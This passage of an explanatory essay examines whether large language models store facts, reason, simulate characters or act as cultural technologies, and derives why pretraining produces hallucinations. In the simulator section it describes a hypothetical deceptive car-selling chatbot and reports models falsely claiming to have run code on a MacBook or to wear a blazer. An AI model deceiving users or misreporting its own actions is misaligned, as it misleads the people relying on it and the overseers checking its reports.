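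Kalai's birthday is a problem for this argument. DeepSeek-V3 gave several different dates for it, and can hardly have believed them all. Perhaps the model had no settled disposition to give any one date, and so had no belief about it. But then it answered a question without believing the answer, and Cappelen and Dever's argument that models have knowledge depends on inferring belief from answers.

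Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole approach. They were replying to Yildirim and Paul, but their main objection applies here too. They argue that LLMs are tools, like maps and abacuses, and that only the people who make and use tools have knowledge. They add that prediction is not understanding. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall may learn that green follows red without realising that a traffic light outside produces them, or knowing what would change the sequence.

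The map example is awkward for anyone who denies that LLMs store facts. A map doesn't know the way home, but people buy maps because they show it. Goddu and colleagues have a good case against calling an LLM a knower, but almost none against calling it a store. The same applies to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025). *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that an LLM's output has no literal meaning because the system lacks the necessary intentions. Even if that is right, a traveller who reads "Ulaanbaatar" on the screen can still use it to book the correct flight.

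Part of the disagreement is over what "know" means. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) take five philosophical definitions of knowledge and work out what each would require of an LLM. Completing a statement correctly, the test Petroni and colleagues used, is not enough to meet most of them. On the most demanding version of "true belief", a model knows a fact only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. No human meets that standard either. A more practical definition requires only that the model also believe the relevant consequences. For example, a model that knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should probably also get his place of residence right. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions.

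### What a database guarantees

People who treat an LLM as a store of facts may expect it to behave like a database. A database guarantees certain things about how it handles the data people enter, but not that the data is true. If a clerk mistypes a birthday, the database will return the wrong date for years.

An unchanged database returns the same record every time it gets the same query, whereas an LLM's answer can vary from one sample to the next. Always choosing the most likely token can remove most of this variation, but that token may be wrong, and the model may not have stored the fact at all. Roberts and colleagues note that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

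A database can also record where each entry came from. Roberts and colleagues concede that their model spreads its knowledge through the weights "in an inexplicable way", while systems that search documents can usually show what they consulted. Users can ask an LLM for its reasons, and Cappelen and Dever are impressed by ChatGPT's detailed defence of the claim that the Velvet Underground influenced punk. But they admit, when discussing a mathematics problem, that the reasons a model gives may have played no part in producing its answer. Retrieval supplies links, but the linked pages may not support the text, as the Munich case showed.

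LLMs do worst when the fact they are asked for isn't stored. A database returns no record for a person it doesn't contain, but BERT always produced a ranked list of answers. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. For example, it guessed that the politician Paul Toungui was a lawyer, then a journalist, then a teacher. T5 likewise made up realistic answers when it was unsure. A model can learn to write "I don't know", but it produces that sentence the same way it produces any other, with no guarantee that it will do so when it should. An encouraging result as early as 2019 was that BERT's first choice was more often right when BERT gave it a high probability.

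Knowledge bases and LLMs are more evenly matched at handling rewording. Petroni and colleagues observe that a knowledge base with a relation called "works-for" will return nothing for a query that uses "is-working-for". An LLM accepts either wording, but its answer may change. Fierro and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. When Petroni and colleagues tried ten different sentences for each of a sample of facts, BERT was among the models least affected by the wording, though it had probably seen many of the sentences in training. These models were small by current standards, so the results show that consistency isn't guaranteed, but not how often a current chatbot contradicts itself.

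Finally, an administrator can change one row of a database without changing the others. Roberts and colleagues had no explicit way to update or remove a fact in T5. Researchers have since learned to edit some facts in the weights, but they can't count on an edit leaving other facts unchanged. It isn't clear that it always should, because if Messi changes clubs, his league and country of residence may need to change as well. A simple database would leave those rows out of date, while an ideal editor of an LLM would update them too and leave everything else unchanged.

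### A blurry JPEG

In 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. This version of the storage view allows for most of these failures. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, and software then rebuilds an approximation of the picture. Lin thinks the comparison, much like "stochastic parrots", made a limited point that other people stretched too far.

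The analogy explains a good deal about memory in language models. A model much smaller than its training text must lose something, and it should keep what many documents repeat and lose what few mention. BERT's scores on capitals and dates of birth fit this pattern. So does the rise in T5's scores with size, since a bigger file can keep more detail. The analogy also explains why errors are hard to notice. The software fills gaps with something that suits the surroundings, so a reconstructed fact looks like a stored one.

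Unlike a blurred photograph, an LLM's output doesn't show where detail has been lost. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave a specific day and month for Kalai's birthday rather than a rough part of the year. The loss is also uneven, because LLMs can reproduce some passages word for word. Lin warns that people who think of all output as copied text overlook both this exact memorisation and the recombination of material.

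Unlike a JPEG, which only reproduces an existing picture, LLMs also write text that was not in their training data. Cappelen and Dever point out that they reject many claims that were in it, too. Even a perfect copy of the web would contain all its mistakes, so a compressed copy should repeat a popular myth about as readily as the web does. If a model corrects the myth instead, it has done something other than decompress. Post-training may have helped, since it aims at better answers rather than a more faithful copy.

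## The case that they are reasoning engines, simulators or cultural tools

Some people who build or study LLMs reject both descriptions and call them reasoning engines, simulators or cultural technologies instead. These three views are easy to confuse because factual recall is secondary in all of them, but they predict different errors.

### Reasoning engines

In March 2023 Sam Altman told ABC News that the right way to think of OpenAI's models was as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". He said they "can also act as a fact database", but he didn't think this was what made them special. He also warned people not to use the system as a primary source of accurate information, according to Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). He was partly expressing a hope, since he wanted the model to "become this reasoning engine over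 time".

The same article reports that OpenAI attributes the model's inventions to its use of deductive reasoning rather than memorisation. This explanation is incomplete, because valid deduction from true premises never produces a falsehood, and nobody could deduce Kalai's birthday from other facts about him. When a model makes up the date, it lacks a fact and its output doesn't indicate this.

Later that year, at a Salesforce conference, Altman said that "we already have good stuff" for looking things up in a database. ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that he tied much of the value of these systems to their hallucinations, because they can come up with new ideas. He said OpenAI could stop them from saying anything they weren't completely sure of, but they would lose their "magic". This is a different defence from the one he gave ABC, since a system could be good at inventing things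 but poor at reasoning.

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy turned this idea into a design that engineers could try to build. He described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", in a post quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things: the network picks up knowledge, and it develops small internal algorithms for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly on anything the internet doesn't cover. People's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns, he argued, whereas an LLM can recite a random string after training on it once or twice. He would remove most of the model's memory and have it look facts up.

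A calculation by Patel helps explain why looking things up works. Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for roughly 0.07 bits per token in the weights. Text in the model's input takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, about 35 million times as much. The ratio compares storage space rather than useful information, so it shouldn't be taken literally. But it fits Karpathy's observation that a model asked about a book will be roughly right, and will do much better with the chapter in its input.

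Karpathy concedes that a cognitive core would need some basic knowledge, though nothing esoteric, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't think. He also expects developers to make the core by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a much better one. The larger model would probably know a great deal, so even a successful cognitive core might depend on an encyclopaedic model for its training.

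If Karpathy is right, engineers could remove many of a model's facts and leave its problem-solving largely intact. The other two descriptions give no reason to expect this, because a store of facts is useless without its contents, and a producer of plausible text has no obvious part that engineers could keep while discarding the rest.

### Whether reasoning can do without knowledge

Recall and reasoning are hard to define separately. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places them on a continuum according to how much a model must transform information before it answers. Naming a capital city takes almost no transformation, proving a theorem takes a lot, and many everyday questions fall in between.

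In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came close to performing the operation Karpathy has in mind, using OLMo-2 7B, a small model with public training data. Their method depends on curvature, or how sharply the prediction error rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the error rises steeply in certain directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they are almost flat when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that matter for many kinds of text stay moderately curved across all of it.

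Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of components C<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>, where v<sub>j</sub> is a pattern in the layer's input, u<sub>i</sub> is a pattern in the error signal at its output, and C<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the connection between them. They gave each component a score λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>, where λ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub> measure how strongly u<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> show up across a sample of text. They then kept enough of the highest-scoring components to make up a chosen share of the total score and set the rest to zero.

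The edited model recited far less memorised text and became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. It could still find facts in a document supplied with the question, and its logical reasoning survived and sometimes improved. This is good evidence that some reasoning still works when much of a model's memory is removed. Arithmetic, which most people would count as reasoning, is an exception. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it depends on narrow, specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sums. A cognitive core might therefore need a calculator as well as a search engine.

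In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) kept the models' weights fixed and varied the documents and questions instead. They generated two sets of more than 6,000 linked documents with the same structure. One set uses real names, and the other consistently replaces them with invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent. A real-name question might ask whom Ryan Reynolds's city of birth was named after (George Vancouver), and the invented-name version asks the same about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis. They call the difference between a model's scores on the two versions its "knowledge advantage gap".

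Without documents, a model has almost no chance of answering the question about Veylan. When Gu and colleagues added retrieval, scores rose in both worlds and the gap between them sometimes narrowed but didn't close. The models could reason about people who were absent from their training data, though less successfully than about people who appeared in it.

The remaining gap has at least two possible explanations, with different implications for the reasoning-engine view. When the search misses a document about Reynolds, the model may remember the missing fact, which it can't do for Veylan. In that case its reasoning could be equally good in both worlds. Alternatively, familiar names may make the reasoning itself easier. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) proposes a test that could help separate these explanations. It gives a model the same problem with no help, with the concepts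 it needs, with clean supporting documents, and with those documents mixed in among irrelevant ones. A model that fails even when given the concepts has a problem with reasoning rather than search.

Recall and reasoning also depend on each other inside the model. The Communications of the ACM article *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes experiments with questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The network first has to identify Stevie Wonder and then find his mother. If it identifies him in too late a layer, too few layers remain to find her, and the answer is wrong. Writing out the intermediate step gives the model another pass through the network.

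*Thinking to Recall* (2026) makes a stronger case that recalling facts can depend on reasoning. It compares models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. Reasoning considerably increased the number of facts the models could produce in at least one of several attempts. Much of the gain came from recalling related facts on the way to the answer. When a model recalled one of these incorrectly, the error could also make the answer wrong.

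This seems to conflict with *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026), which cites findings that reasoning models are less accurate on factual questions and hallucinate more than comparable models without reasoning. Both results could be true. A model that tries more possibilities can score higher when a fact counts if it appears in any of several attempts, but its hallucination rate rises with each wrong possibility it presents as fact. The comparisons also differ, because a separately trained reasoning model may have changed in other ways. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) found that reasoning helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but could hurt in subjects that depend on knowledge.

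Yang also found that larger models improve at both knowledge and reasoning, but more at knowledge. This suggests that a model loses facts faster than reasoning as it shrinks, which is encouraging for small cores. Patel notes that gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion weights, is much better than the original GPT-4, which he puts at over a trillion. But Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, observes that bigger models generally solve problems better and stay coherent for longer when they use tools. A core that must look things up would need that coherence. The decisive experiment would give a small model good search and compare it with a large model on problems unfamiliar to both. The evidence so far suggests that a model could hold much less trivia, but not that it could reason without knowledge.

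### Simulators

A dialogue system usually begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and sometimes includes sample conversations. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that the most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say, so the model in effect plays a role. The user's messages are also in the input, so they can change the role. For example, if a conversation starts to read like a love triangle, the model may reply as a rejected lover would.

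Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the network together with the sampling software, from the characters it produces, which they call simulacra. The simulator has no beliefs or goals, but a character can behave as if it had both. Nor does the simulator settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name something else that fits equally well. (They note that hidden notes would solve this, and many current systems do write such notes before they answer.)

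The account is most useful on false statements, which it divides into three kinds. A model can simply make something up. It can state something false "in good faith", when it plays a truthful character but its weights contain wrong or outdated information. Or it can play a deceiver. The account's example of good faith is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which answers that France are the champions, as a knowledgeable person would have done in 2018.

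Users can often tell these cases apart by asking again. Invented answers vary widely between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday did, while outdated answers stay much the same. A deceptive chatbot may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to give different people different answers. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot selling overpriced cars to two buyers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. A user can catch the lie by playing each buyer in turn.

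Role-play also explains how a model can be wrong in the voice of an expert. Telling it to answer as a cardiologist makes the vocabulary and confidence of cardiologists more likely, and may draw out better information than a plain question would. But the instruction can't add any cardiology that the weights lack, and the model can still sound like an expert when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A real cardiologist would sometimes say "I don't know", so we can't predict from role-play alone whether the model will admit ignorance or answer confidently. One reason to expect a confident answer is that people who don't know the answer to a medical question seldom publish an article about it, so text in an expert's voice mostly contains answers.

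Shanahan and colleagues limited their claims to models without post-training, and weren't sure how well their account would apply after it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it largely still applies. In their view, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why models sometimes make false claims about themselves that would be reasonable from a human in the same job. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

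The bird-name experiment is better evidence. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Nobody had trained it on the number of states. If an LLM were only a store of facts, learning new bird names should not change an unrelated fact. The plausible-language view can explain the result afterwards, but the simulator view predicts it, because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues admit that they don't know how complete their account is.

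This account is probably incomplete, because the character doesn't seem to control everything. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and Aristotle. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones by the network's internal activity, and set its scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these figures, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Yet the probe's scores for false claims from the character's era rose by only 0.05, and the model defended those claims only 14% of the time when challenged. With a more thorough form of character training, the scores rose by 0.12 and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

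So a model can output the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth while its internal activity still marks the claim as false. This fits the comparison with an actor better than it fits Shanahan and colleagues' phrase "role-play all the way down". Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text, not whether it is true. If so, the experiment would show only that the model's internal activity still tracks plausibility while the model plays a role.

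*ANIMASK* (2026) found something similar in fiction. It had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared their choices with those the same models made without a character. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default choice was already acceptable for the character. Where the two diverged, the model was more cautious than the character, and the stories came out flatter than the originals. A user who asks for a blunt expert may therefore get answers that sound like the expert but are as cautious as the assistant's usual ones.

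### Cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, focus on the people whose writing went into the model, whereas the reasoning engine and simulator accounts focus on the model itself. Their *Science* article draws on political science, psychology, statistics and sociology. It compares LLMs to writing, print and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise that information into new forms.

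A market price is their clearest example. The price of bread sums up a great deal about harvests, wages and rents. This summary is lossy, meaning that it leaves out details nobody can recover from it, but a shopper can still act on it. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot itself knows how to get a job.

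The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, describes LLMs as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (CRS, 2025). The view differs from the storage view, though this description makes them sound alike. An LLM can turn an argument into a sonnet or cut a contract down to a paragraph, whereas a library returns the books that people put into it. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies covers this reworking, which the library comparison leaves out.

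Farrell and colleagues predict that LLMs will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in those that are rare or entirely new. The contrast between capital cities and obscure birthdays supports the first part. The second part is doubtful for current systems, which have solved new mathematical problems. Post-training that uses automatic checks may explain the exception. When developers reward a model for writing proofs that pass a program's checks, the model learns from something other than a summary of what people wrote. Farrell and colleagues discuss human ratings of answers, but not this kind of training.

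They also say that hallucinations are endemic because LLMs "have no conception of truth and falsity". That claim is too strong if the probe used by Sturgeon and colleagues really does respond to truth, and the comparison with markets doesn't require it. Prices can mislead people even when every trader is honest and well informed, because prices leave out costs such as carbon emissions unless a government taxes them. Before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market. The equivalent worry about LLMs is that the summary will lack whatever the written record leaves out, and that better reasoning won't necessarily reveal the omission.

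The cultural view also implies that LLMs could reduce the supply of facts. If they answer questions so well that people stop paying for newspapers and reference books, fewer people will be paid to find things out, and later models will have less accurate text to learn from. The view that LLMs produce plausible language also implies that their accuracy depends on their training text, but it leaves out who pays for that text.

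Farrell and colleagues look for remedies in institutions as well as in the models. Editors, peer review and libel law, for example, address falsehoods in print without changing the printing press. The Munich court's decision to treat Google's AI summaries as the company's own statements is an early example of this approach.

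## What pretraining rewards

People who call LLMs producers of plausible language often say that pretraining never rewarded truth, but those who call them stores of facts can reply that predicting true text well requires knowing facts. The pretraining loss is simple enough that readers can check both claims by hand.

### Cross-entropy

Suppose a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 at that position. The penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. If the network had given it only 0.01, the penalty would have been 6.6 bits. Cross-entropy is the average of such penalties. For whole texts, Kalai and colleagues write it as

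L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[−log p̂(x)]

where p is the distribution that the training text comes from, p̂ is the model's distribution, and E<sub>x∼p</sub> means the average over texts x drawn from p. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) this is the average number of bits it takes to encode text from p with a code that suits p̂. The formula contains no term for whether x is true.

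Suppose 90% of the relevant texts name Canberra as Australia's capital and 10% make the common mistake of naming Sydney. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the truth, but its average loss is higher, at 0.9 × 0.0145 + 0.1 × 6.644, or about 0.68 bits.

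| Probability of Canberra / Sydney | Loss in bits if 10% of texts name Sydney | Loss in bits if every text names Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 1 / 0 | infinite | 0 |

Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching its training texts, so it rewards truth only where those texts are true. The best-scoring model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the texts, mistakes included, and gives the right answer full probability only when every text is right.

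The example ignores context, so it makes the loss look worse for truth than it usually is. Suppose half of the texts are reference works that always name Canberra, and the other half are casual posts that name Sydney 20% of the time. The overall split is still 90 to 10. But a model that can tell them apart has an average loss of only 0.36 bits, so pretraining rewards it for learning which kinds of writing are reliable. After a passage that reads like an encyclopaedia, the model will give Canberra a probability close to 1.

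If the software always takes the most likely token instead of sampling, the 0.9/0.1 model will never answer "Sydney". This method can give the right answer even when most texts are wrong. If 40% of texts named Canberra and 20% each named Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the model would still answer "Canberra". A single popular myth is much more harmful than scattered mistakes because it can become the most likely answer.

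Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks from scratch on text that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. The usual test compares the right answer with one wrong answer, so a model that only copies frequencies will pass whenever the wrong answers are scattered. Krestnikov compared the right answer with all the possible wrong answers together, a test on which such a model scores exactly 50%. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to answer length. In another comparison, the score fell from 5 points above the copying baseline to 7 points below it once the model could learn which wrong answer to expect. The models filtered out some irregular errors but, with one exception, not errors that followed a rule.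 They were trained only on mathematical problems, so the result may not apply to a model trained on a wide range of text about the same subject.

### When every text is true

If every training text were true, a model that exactly matched the distribution the texts are drawn from would never make an error, because it would give every false statement a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this but point out that such a model would need a prohibitive amount of training text. Developers have only a sample, so the model has to estimate how likely all the other texts are.

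A model that predicts text well can still produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if the same model writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because the plausible lunches it could describe vastly outnumber the ones people actually ate.

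### The Is-It-Valid task

Kalai and colleagues turned this observation into a general bound. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into V, the valid strings, and E, the errors. For birthdays, V contains the right date for each person, and E contains the other 364. The training distribution p produces only valid strings. The base model, which is the network after pretraining but before post-training, has a distribution p̂ over the same strings. Its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that it generates an error.

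They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test examples are valid strings drawn from p, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. The classifier must label each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this job if one counts a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error strings. The share of examples that it labels wrongly is err<sub>iiv</sub>. Kalai and colleagues prove that

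err ≥ 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid strings, so |V|/|E| is tiny when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of strings to which the model assigns probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model produces strings from A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

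The proof deals separately with errors that the classifier accepts and valid strings that it rejects. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the Is-It-Valid test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>. Rejected valid strings all lie outside A, where the model's total probability must be within δ of p's. The model gives each valid string outside A at most 1/|E|, so together these strings account for at most |V|/|E| of its probability there, and the rest falls on errors.

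Suppose texts mention 1,000 people equally often, and the training text gives birthdays for 800 of them. A good model gives each of the 800 known statements a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each of those guesses gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up a tenth of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.1. Both p̂ and p give the known statements a total of 0.8, so δ is zero. The bound is then 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

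### Models that escape the bound

A model that only repeats its training text would produce each of the 800 known statements with probability 1/800 and never make an error. This is consistent with the bound because the model is miscalibrated. It gives the known statements a total probability of 1, while p gives them 0.8, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" also makes no errors, since that answer counts as valid, and its δ is close to 1 if the training text seldom contains the phrase. Both models predict text badly. The first gives zero probability to every true statement about the other 200 people, so its cross-entropy is infinite.

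Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. They multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slight adjustment of s would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. The network must be flexible enough to make such an adjustment, but it need not have learned much, because a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero.

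The loss in this argument is an average over the whole distribution p, not over the texts developers collected. On the collected texts alone, a model that reproduces them exactly has the lowest possible loss. So the bound applies to models that predict new text well, which is what developers want from pretraining, but it might not apply to a model that has badly overfitted its training text.

There is some evidence that real base models are calibrated. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the plots, note that this kind of calibration differs from the kind in their theorem, which concerns the facts in freely generated text.

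None of this makes hallucination inevitable for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model and a correct function, which would presumably include "I don't know", so the two results can both be true.

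### Facts that appear once

The bound is only useful if one can estimate err<sub>iiv</sub>, and for arbitrary facts there is a simple way to do so. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new as the share of the sample made up of items that have appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species.

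Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in 2023. Their simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300·|Facts|/|Possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that every fact in the training text is true, and that all the unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about people's lunches described a lunch that no other post mentioned, a calibrated model would make up about half of its own.

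The 2025 paper reaches the same conclusion through the Is-It-Valid task and extends the analysis to include questions and the answer "I don't know". It assumes that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. A model's output can't depend on a birthday that was missing from its training text, so the proof can treat the date as if it were picked after training finished. The classifier will therefore do no better than chance on average, no matter how it labels the dates for that person.

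Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors needn't fall on the facts that appeared once. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text, including the facts that appeared once, and guesses only about people whose birthdays were absent. The number of facts that appear once is just a way to estimate how many are absent.

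The 20% is also a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a training set states birthdays 100 times, 80 times for eight celebrities and once each for 20 other people. The rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people appear only once. The predicted error rate assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. A genealogist who asks only about obscure people should expect a far higher error rate than the bound.

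An error rate of 20% is a fair expectation but not quite a guarantee, because the full bound subtracts a few terms from it. With N training examples, these terms are 2/364 for birthdays, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for chance variation in the sample, and δ. Even with perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples, and it takes about 100 million to raise it to 18%.

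Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2023 bound experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They had hoped to work out how much each term contributes to hallucination, but the amounts varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. They therefore claim only a qualitative relationship between hallucination, facts that appear once and miscalibration. In a talk, Vempala called his work with Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical", so the 20% is not a sound basis for forecasting a particular chatbot's error rate.

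More text doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and developers also remove duplicates from their training text. But the theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent the kinds of facts that usually appear several times. Publications usually appear several times because authors and libraries list them in many places, yet made-up references were among the most notorious hallucinations of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

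### Limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, develop the idea that models hallucinate because their capacity is limited. They assume a closed world, in which the training text contains no errors and any claim it doesn't contain counts as false. The model then only has to recognise the facts in the text, not guess about facts missing from it. Guo and Li ask how much memory this takes when true claims are a tiny fraction of all the plausible ones.

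Their formula gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits per fact for a system that accepts every true claim and wrongly accepts a share ε of the false ones. Limiting wrong acceptances to one false claim in a thousand takes about 10 bits per fact, and limiting them to one in a million takes about 20. Even one in a thousand is a lot, because there are so many false claims. With 364 wrong dates per person, a system with that error rate would accept roughly one wrong birthday for every three people.

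Guo and Li prove that, if a model has too little memory and the loss is cross-entropy, its best strategy is to be highly confident in every true claim and in some false ones, and to give the remaining false ones no credence. They found this tendency in small networks they trained on random strings, and in LLMs they trained further on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs. One might instead expect a model with too little memory to forget some facts or to become less sure of all of them.

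Guo and Li's account complements the bound from Kalai and colleagues because it covers facts that were in the training text. The two accounts seem to predict different errors. If a person's birthday wasn't in the training text, a calibrated model should spread its probability over many dates, so its answer should change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Kalai's birthday. A model that has wrongly accepted a date as fact because it lacked memory should presumably repeat it. Guo and Li's account also explains why retrieval helps, since documents in the input don't use up memory in the weights. But their model of memory is idealised, and they have to argue separately that networks with billions of weights run short of it. They say that general patterns and individual facts share the same weights, and that training usually favours the patterns because they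 reduce the loss more.

### Whether next-word prediction is to blame

Kalai and colleagues correctly claim that their result doesn't depend on next-word prediction. Their proof uses only the probabilities of whole strings. A document's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so lowering the loss on tokens is the same task as lowering the loss on documents.

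Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two, show how a particular architecture can add errors. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". A trigram model makes the same prediction for both because both end in "out of". Kalai and colleagues show that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair, although the rule for choosing the pronoun is perfectly regular.

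Letter counting is a more recent example. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and answered one. The task is hard partly because the network receives tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model rather than to the lack of a pattern to learn, and R1's success supports that explanation.

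### A missing pattern or the wrong target

Someone who thinks LLMs merely produce plausible language could cite these theorems as proof. Pretraining rewards a model only for matching its training text, and even a model that matches it very well will make things up. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

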